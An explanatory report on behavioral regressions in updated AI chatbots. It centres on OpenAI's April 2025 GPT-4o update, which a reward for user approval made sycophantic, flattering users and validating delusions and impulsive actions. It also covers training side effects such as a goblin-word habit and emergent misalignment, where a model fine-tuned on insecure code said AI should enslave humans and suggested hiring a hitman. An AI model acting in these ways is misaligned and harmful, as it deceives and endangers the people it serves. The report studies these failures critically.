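# Behavioral Regressions from Routine Updates to Widely Used AI Models

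## What changes in a deployed model, and what counts as a regression

A behavioral regression is a change to an AI model that makes it behave worse than the previous version by a stated standard. Behavior here includes most of what a user notices in the answers, such as how much the model flatters, how well it keeps track of a long conversation, how tersely it writes, and whether it follows formatting instructions. Regressions often result from ordinary maintenance. Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keep changing them after release, usually to improve them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model's answers had become too agreeable. Such a change can reach many people at once, since a billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6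 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

### The layers behind an answer

Several layers produce a chatbot's answer, and a company can change each of them without touching the others or the name on the menu.

A deployed model is built on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it continues a given text. Pre-training, which takes months, produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, shapes how the model answers and behaves, often through a reward signal, a score used to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 essay from AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the base model "just a fancy autocomplete". They explain that its manner of chatting comes from post-training, which is cheap enough for companies to repeat regularly.

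OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, all under the same name. The January 2025 update moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and made it use more emoji; the March update reduced emoji use. OpenAI told users little about the August 2024 update except that people tended to prefer the new version, and added that describing such differences precisely was still a research problem.

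The company can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, without retraining the model. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational.

The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings. In a long conversation, it may shrink the earlier material to save room, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ChatGPT's harness also contains a router, which picks a model for each message. OpenAI had been routing conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025 it began routing them to a retrained GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model.

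Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, and a setting controls how much. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same change accidentally lowered a third level, Extended, which users choose when they want more thinking. OpenAI restored it 25 days later, on February 4.

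Finally, serving software runs the weights on the company's machines. OpenAI announced in its developer *Changelog* on February 3, 2026, that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster with the same weights. On March 13, it fixed a bug in the component that converts images into input for GPT-5.4 and said that some answers about images might improve. The fix changed the model's outputs but not its name, and developers received it automatically.

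These layers are hard to tell apart from outside. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) notes that a shift in behavior may come from new weights, a modified safety policy, a change in serving or randomness, since the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. In the paper's own trial, a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, and saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another, so chance remains a good explanation.

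### Snapshots and aliases

Developers who build products on a model reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and they have to name the model they want. They can name a snapshot, which is a fixed, usually dated version, or an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI pointed the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` to a snapshot from December 15, 2025. Applications that used the alias changed models that day, while those that specified `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06` stayed on the older snapshot. Another alias, `chat-latest`, is meant to change with whatever model ChatGPT currently uses.

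In *Backward compatibility*, a page of its API documentation, OpenAI classes differences in behavior between snapshots as backward-compatible, though a developer might expect them to count as breaking changes, the software term for alterations that can stop existing programs from working. OpenAI advises developers to pin a version (that is, to request a particular snapshot) and to run their own tests. Pinning fixes the weights, but other changes may still reach a pinned model, since OpenAI's entries on the faster GPT-5.2 and the repaired image component make no exception for dated snapshots.

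ChatGPT's users see product names, which can be less specific than aliases. In August 2026 OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and released the result only in ChatGPT's Chat section. The versions in Work, the section for longer office tasks, and Codex, the programming tool, did not change, so one name covered two models. Since October 7, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, "GPT-6" in Chat has meant GPT-6 Sol for paying subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for people on the Free and Go plans. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, shows that three weeks later OpenAI made GPT-6 less prone to flatter users. The update covered Free, Go and signed-out users, but on Plus and Pro it changed only the fallback model used when someone runs out of messages, so two users could have given different, correct answers about whether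 "GPT-6" had changed.

### Three meanings of "older model"

People use "older model" for three quite different things, and GPT-4o has been all of them.

In April 2025, GPT-4o was a mature default. OpenAI offered newer models, including GPT-4.5 and o3, but most visitors still got GPT-4o without choosing it, and OpenAI was still retraining it. It became a legacy model, one still in service after the provider has released a successor, only when GPT-5 appeared. GPT-5 replaced it as the default on August 7, 2025, according to 9to5Mac. Users typically have to look for a legacy model in a menu. When OpenAI announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 in May 2026, for instance, only paying users could reach them, through a settings page, and the company gave limited usage as its reason for retiring them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

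The remaining sense is the pinned snapshot sold to developers. In August 2026, OpenAI still listed `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` among its API model names, half a year after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

These differences matter for any claim that regressions cluster in older models. A mature default has a very large number of users and gets frequent updates. A legacy model has fewer users and may get no further training, while a pinned snapshot should not change at all. The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 was a mature default at the time, so citing it as a neglected legacy model gets the chronology wrong.

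### Two standards, and two things that resemble a regression

A change counts as a regression only against a stated standard. One standard is the previous version. Testers can give both versions the same prompts and look for places where the new one does worse. The other standard is what the developer has said the model should do. OpenAI sets this out in its Model Spec, which defines "how we want our AI models to behave" (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The edition announced in that post came out on February 12, 2025. Another, dated April 11, was the public standard when GPT-4o changed two weeks later.

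The two standards can disagree. A new version may write worse poetry than its predecessor without contradicting any published intention. It may also violate the Spec in the same way its predecessor did, which is an old defect rather than a regression. Neither standard covers everything. OpenAI notes that the Spec includes commitments about training intent and deployment constraints, which tests of the model's answers cannot directly measure. The Spec also changes. OpenAI's revision of October 29, 2026 removed most of the detailed guidance on style, leaving less to judge a change of tone against. A fair judgment of an update therefore uses the version of the Spec in force on the day of release.

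An intended change is not a regression just because some users dislike it. In August 2025, after complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer, with touches such as "Good question". Fla reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses* that the company's internal tests found no increase in flattery. People will disagree about whether such phrases are pleasant or grating. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) said users had "openly rebelled" over personality changes and reported that OpenAI was adding presets such as "Professional" and "Quirky", a sensible response to differences in taste. Dislike is evidence of a regression when it points to something checkable, such as praise for a bad plan that the previous version would have criticized.

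Users also sometimes complain that a model has got worse when it has not been updated. In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had deteriorated. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of its flaws. He also argued that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue. This argument is stronger, because without a dated record of changes nobody outside the company can tell a real decline from an imagined one.

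### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), a well-known early attempt to settle the question by measurement, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. For the programming test, they took the 50 latest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises with an automatic judge. They asked for code only and submitted each reply unedited. The judge accepted 26 of the 50 replies (52%) from the March version of GPT-4 and five (10%) from the June version.

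The cause was mostly punctuation. The June version put its code between marks that chat windows use to format code, and the judge rejected those marks as invalid Python. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this did not show whether the model could still program, because a model may have a capability and fail to display it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the paper had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct, but the October 2023 revision did. With the extra text removed, March's score stayed at 52% and June's rose to 70%. June's lead of nine problems out of 50 is modest and may be luck, but the result rules out the idea that GPT-4 had lost four fifths of its programming ability.

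The change was plainly a regression in how well GPT-4 followed the instruction to send only code, though not in the correctness of the code itself. Software that passed GPT-4's replies straight to a Python interpreter would have stopped working. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that it is little comfort to users that an ability still exists if they need a new prompt to reach it.

The argument over arithmetic was harder to resolve. The original test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They interpreted this as a change in the model's habitual answer, with both versions equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy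 still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%.

The two results are compatible because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about half of composites are even and only about one in twenty has no factor below 30. The March version could catch the easy ones when told to think step by step. The June version did not follow that instruction, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. The model had lost something useful, at least with that prompt, but much less than a general ability to test for primes. When asked about 19,997, the March model listed the primes up to 139 and said that none divided it. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor call it pretense because the model never did the divisions.

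In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named two of the difficulties here: prompt sensitivity, where a result reflects the wording of the question more than the model, and construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Strict scoring can mislead in the same way. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, largely because the June version capitalized the word inside the brackets. Format helped the June version on a question-answering program that required a set layout. GPT-4's exact-match score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, and in the March failure they examined, the model had found the right answer but formatted it incorrectly.

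Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, a precaution that many later complaints about declining models lack. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, compared with 2.8% when they repeated the March version and 7.0% when they repeated June's, so randomness alone cannot explain the shift. Their medical exam results show why average accuracy is not enough to measure a change. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A change from right to wrong is called a negative flip, and an overall score can hide many of them.

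Chen and colleagues found the fall from 52% to 10% by comparing two dated snapshots, so Chishti and colleagues are not quite right that it happened "without any version change". A developer who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept its behavior for as long as OpenAI kept it running, which in 2023 meant a few months.

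## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, from training to rollback

Most of what outsiders know about the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 comes from two accounts. OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the incident, its causes and the planned remedies. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) covers the episode as part of a New York Times investigation, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymous. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about flattery.

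### What changed in training

OpenAI trained the update by its usual method. The company first trains a base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts and learns from their scores on a set of reward signals. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

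Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. In April the adjustments included better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter or agree with users even when that sacrifices truth or the users' interests.

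The feedback adjustment added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The postmortem omits the weights and what the primary signal measured. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update afterward concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

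Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected the thumbs data for years but had apparently never used it this way before. But OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, so the new part may have been the extra signal or its weight. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

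### A toy example of reward weights

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user presents a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to approval, with the rest going to the primary signal. The totals are:

- frank reply: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.7 − 0.2*w*
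- flattering reply: 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.4 + 0.5*w* is greater than 0.7 − 0.2*w*, that is, when *w* is greater than 3/7 (about 0.43). Above that value, training makes the flattering reply more likely.

This can happen even if engineers leave the primary signal at full strength. If they add an approval signal at more than three quarters of that strength, approval's share of the total passes 3/7.

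The example also shows why testing each change separately may miss the problem. If approval starts with a weight of 0.2 and two changes each add 0.15, either change alone brings the weight to 0.35, and the frank reply still wins, 0.63 to 0.575. Both together bring it to 0.5, and the flattering reply wins, 0.65 to 0.60. Real training involves far more signals and responses, and its effects can spread from one kind of conversation to others, so the point at which flattery starts to win would be much harder to find in a real model.

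### What each review could see

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of review before launch.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts before users see it, covered mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They could show whether the new version had lost a skill, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI later said that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Such tests can also miss sycophancy if they grade only a single answer. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight more recent models, and 94% of the sycophancy failures it cited came after the first reply. OpenAI's postmortem does not give the length of its test conversations.

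Experienced model designers talked with the new version in expert spot checks, called "vibe checks" internally. People can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, and some testers did say that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But spot checks produce impressions, which are hard to weigh against numbers. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and according to the postmortem, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

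Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, though OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. None of these tests covered undeserved praise for an ordinary user's bad plan. OpenAI reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, for frontier models and risky new products.

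The last review was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of people on the old version. Users liked the update, but the test could not show whether its answers were good, because people may rate empty praise as highly as good advice. The test was an especially poor check on this update because OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs data, so the model was likely to do well on measures of user approval.

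None of the four reviews included a specific test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI had written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the deployment process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was developing sycophancy tests and that its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to two public datasets for testing sycophancy. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company should definitely have had such tests, but also asked what they would have shown. A test would have stopped this update only if OpenAI had also decided in advance what score was too high.

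### The decision to launch HH

According to the Times account, OpenAI engineers built many candidates for the release with slightly different training recipes and narrowed them to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A candidate known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI therefore used user approval both as a reward during training and to choose among the finished candidates, so if flattery raises approval, both steps favor it.

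Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it went too far to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with the postmortem's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than "slightly off" suggests.

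OpenAI weighed the warning against the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that tracking usage had been controversial when OpenAI started doing it in early 2023. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, defended the practice by saying that people return to a product because it is useful.

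Often they do, but OpenAI had some reason to doubt that more use was always good for people. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them, but it makes a higher return rate weak evidence that an update is good for users.

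OpenAI launched HH because the people who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right, although the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The postmortem does not report how often testers had found earlier updates slightly off without any harm following, and a company that held back every update on such an impression might release very few. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch just long enough to give HH and the version then in use the same prompts containing bad plans and false beliefs, and compare the replies.

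### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished on April 25. Its release note for April 25 listed better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users began complaining almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Fortune described a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged someone who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. In a case collected by Georgetown Law, a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth". These posts don't show how common such answers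 were, but OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model not only flattered users but sometimes validated doubts, fueled anger or urged impulsive actions.

The company spent two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear something had gone wrong. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) includes wording that a user extracted before and after the edit. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

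The system message that launched with the update did not cause the regression, as OpenAI later confirmed. It looked like the cause at the time because Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote that it had unintended effects. OpenAI used a new prompt as a temporary workaround while it replaced the model. Three months later, Georgetown Law still listed McLaughlin's remark among the explanations, without OpenAI's correction.

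A prompt edit is quick, but it may not go far enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than changes in post-training do, and Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no quick fix for sycophancy. However, *FIGS* found that a system prompt telling the newer GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its failure rate on 390 sycophancy scenarios from 27.4% to 3.1%. The same prompt also raised failures from 0.9% to 15.5% on 110 scenarios that check whether a model still gives validation where it is due. An emergency instruction against flattery therefore also needs to be tested for whether it makes the model too cold.

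On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours, which the company attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. Altman announced on April 29 that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

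### The version OpenAI restored

The previous version, called GG internally, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", which was true compared with HH. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates.

OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by rolling back further, so it kept GG and adjusted its system prompt. OpenAI's March 27 release note had praised GG's problem-solving and its understanding of what users meant, and did not mention flattery. OpenAI's release notes list no further retraining of GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August.

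The rollback from HH to GG undid the regression but did not make GPT-4o meet the Model Spec. HH was worse than GG, but according to the Times, GG was also sycophantic. In choosing a rollback target, OpenAI had to weigh skills it could measure against a fault it had no deployment test for, so the harm of keeping GG was easy to underestimate.

The distinction also matters when people assign blame for harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Times does not trace these cases to HH, which was in general use for only a few days. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before HH came out, and died in April. His parents filed a wrongful-death suit in August 2025, and by November OpenAI faced five such suits. The claims in these suits about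 what caused the deaths are allegations.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The postmortem listed six improvements to the release process. The public evidence for them is uneven:

| Promise of May 2, 2025 | Public evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Approve model behavior explicitly at each launch, and let problems such as deception or personality block it | Unclear. The release notes record no launch blocked for personality, but they would not normally mention an update that never came out |
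| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates | None in the release notes up to August 2026 |
| Give spot checks more weight in the final decision | Not visible from outside |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Good evidence for sycophancy |
| Test better whether models follow the Model Spec | Partial, through new tests for sycophancy and for responses to distress |
| Announce even subtle updates and state their known limitations | Mixed. Announcements are common, stated limitations much less so |

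For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On its offline evaluation, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users. Measuring sycophancy directly fixes the central fault of the April A/B test, which had measured only whether people liked the model. But if the same scoring method supplies both the training reward and the test, a model may learn to avoid the flattery that the scorer detects and keep subtler forms. OpenAI does not say in the system card whether it used separate methods.

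Outside testing supports the direction of the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less sycophantic and pushed back more with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn with GPT-5. The study also compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with another group's August results and found a complete reversal in behavior, so a favorable score at launch may not stay accurate for long.

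OpenAI has also begun publishing safety reports on some updates to existing models. The April update did not get a system card because in 2025 OpenAI had reserved them for big new launches. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an October 3 update on which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. It reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behavior, although it came out 24 days after the update. In August 2026, OpenAI published a similar report for its update to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its first dedicated tests of behavior toward users under 18.

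OpenAI's communication improved less consistently. The company announced the August 2025 update that made GPT-5 warmer, even though it considered the change subtle. The announcement, which a user copied into the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, cited internal tests but gave no figures for them. A June 2025 voice update came with a list of known limitations, including unintended sounds that resembled advertisements. The notes on the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant updates of February 10 and March 16, 2026 describe only improvements. OpenAI did not disclose the January 10 cut in thinking time in its release notes until an entry dated February 4.

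The commercial pressure behind the launch of HH also appears to have persisted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Usage figures were therefore still a company target six months after HH, though this does not show that they overrode a warning again.

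Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of the promised changes. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The GPT-5 figures, released eight days later, partly addressed the complaint about technical details. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing. If the records include the April 2025 launch review, they could show what Model Behavior told the people who approved HH.

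## How training for one trait changes behavior elsewhere

OpenAI rewarded user approval when training GPT-4o's April 2025 update, and the updated model flattered users. That connection is easy to see in hindsight, but training can also change behavior that seems to have little to do with its target. In one harmless but unusually well-documented case, OpenAI noticed in November 2025 that its models were putting more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to a reward for one optional personality.

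### A reward that favored goblins

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which changes the system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt described a playful, wise mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its models in this style, with a reward signal that scored how well answers fit it.

OpenAI did not intend to reward mentions of goblins. To find the cause of these mentions, it used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with those words higher. That figure counts datasets, so it does not measure how large the preference was. But even a small preference can have a large effect, because training applies it repeatedly. If each round raised the odds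 of a goblin mention by a hypothetical 5%, a hundred rounds would multiply them by about 130.

OpenAI had first suspected the personality because of where the goblins appeared. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its mention rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

- Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
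- all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in all others (26.7 / 0.342). If the models had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. Still, a third of them were in responses to people who were not using Nerdy.

### How the habit reached other conversations

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, it tracked how often the model used creature words with and without that prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

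A habit trained in the Nerdy setting can spread to others because they all use the same weights. A system prompt changes only the model's input, while training changes the weights themselves. Suppose training multiplies the odds that a response mentions a goblin by ten in every setting. A rate of 1 in 100 in Nerdy becomes about 9 in 100, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 elsewhere becomes about 1 in 1,000. The relative growth is nearly the same, but few people outside Nerdy would notice. The habit can therefore spread to every setting while remaining far more common in Nerdy.

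The change was less uniform across personalities in the released models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures do not contradict OpenAI's training measurements, because they compare two finished models that differ in much besides the Nerdy reward. But they suggest that the habit spread most readily to styles resembling Nerdy.

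OpenAI wrote only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training. That caution is appropriate because the company did not describe the direct test, which would have been an otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment modeled partly on the goblins. They fine-tuned two small open models, training the finished models further on a small dataset. They taught four behaviors, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. Then they measured containment, which is how much more often a behavior appeared under its training prompt than under the others. Behaviors spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between distance from the default and containment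 was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A habit taught under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while habits taught under some more distinctive prompts did not.

Earlier training also mattered. The researchers first trained the model to reproduce its default answers on ordinary web text while under a playful prompt. When they later taught sycophancy, the gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 26.0 points to 5.6. A company that trains in many stages could therefore weaken the separation between personalities before it teaches any of them a new habit. However, the goblin models in this study learned by imitating examples, while OpenAI's learned from rewards.

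### How model outputs became training data

Companies also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, often ones generated by their own models. OpenAI describes how this created a loop. The Nerdy reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Imitating them made the model even more likely to produce creature words, including in answers that could become later examples. Once the words are in the examples, removing the reward is no longer enough to reverse the increase.

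OpenAI had an early chance to notice that ChatGPT was using "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked to include them in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175%, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

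A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, which is still very few if the word was rare to begin with. If one response in 10,000 had contained a goblin, the rise would have brought that to fewer than three in 10,000. OpenAI does not give the actual rate, but says that the prevalence did not look especially alarming. A single "little goblin" was harmless, and no test score had dropped. The low prevalence was a good reason not to withdraw GPT-5.1, but a weaker reason to leave the cause unexplained, since a release had nearly tripled the use of one odd word. Investigating every such change would waste a lot of time, but if OpenAI had compared the rewards then instead of months later, it might have found the cause before the habit reached another model.

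Mentions of goblins increased more sharply with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By then some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI traced the cause, retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after Nerdy was retired.

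OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the fix came too late for that model. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with those two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

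Outsiders needed a lot of data to confirm the pattern. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post, quotes Arena, a site where people compare models. Arena found the creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. The blogger tried for about an hour and could not get a goblin out of basic one-message chats, which is unsurprising for a rare habit. If the habit appears in one response in 1,000, a tester who tries 50 prompts has about a 95% chance of missing it.

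### Small shifts across many traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of spread systematically. They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, including sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking, in three open models. Their methods included imitation of 50 example answers and reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward. Other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target. Some side effects would be hard to guess. For example, imitating cooperative answers made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

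Imitation and reward training also had different side effects. The correlation between them was only 0.42, so testing one method is a poor way to predict the side effects of the other. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects of imitation, its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured effects. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so results for individual pairings, such as cooperation and harmful compliance, need to be replicated.

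Even training on examples meant to teach no particular trait moved the scores. In one model the shifts were about half as large as the usual side effects. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that preferences for particular animals rose and fell irregularly during training on data that favored none of them. A before-and-after comparison can therefore lead researchers to blame a new reward for a change that almost any further training would have caused. They can avoid this mistake by training a control model on neutral data.

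### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Training on a narrow task can have serious side effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without comment or explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, and it advised one user to consider hiring a hitman to kill her husband.

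On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, meaning answers that were harmful in ways its developers never intended. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

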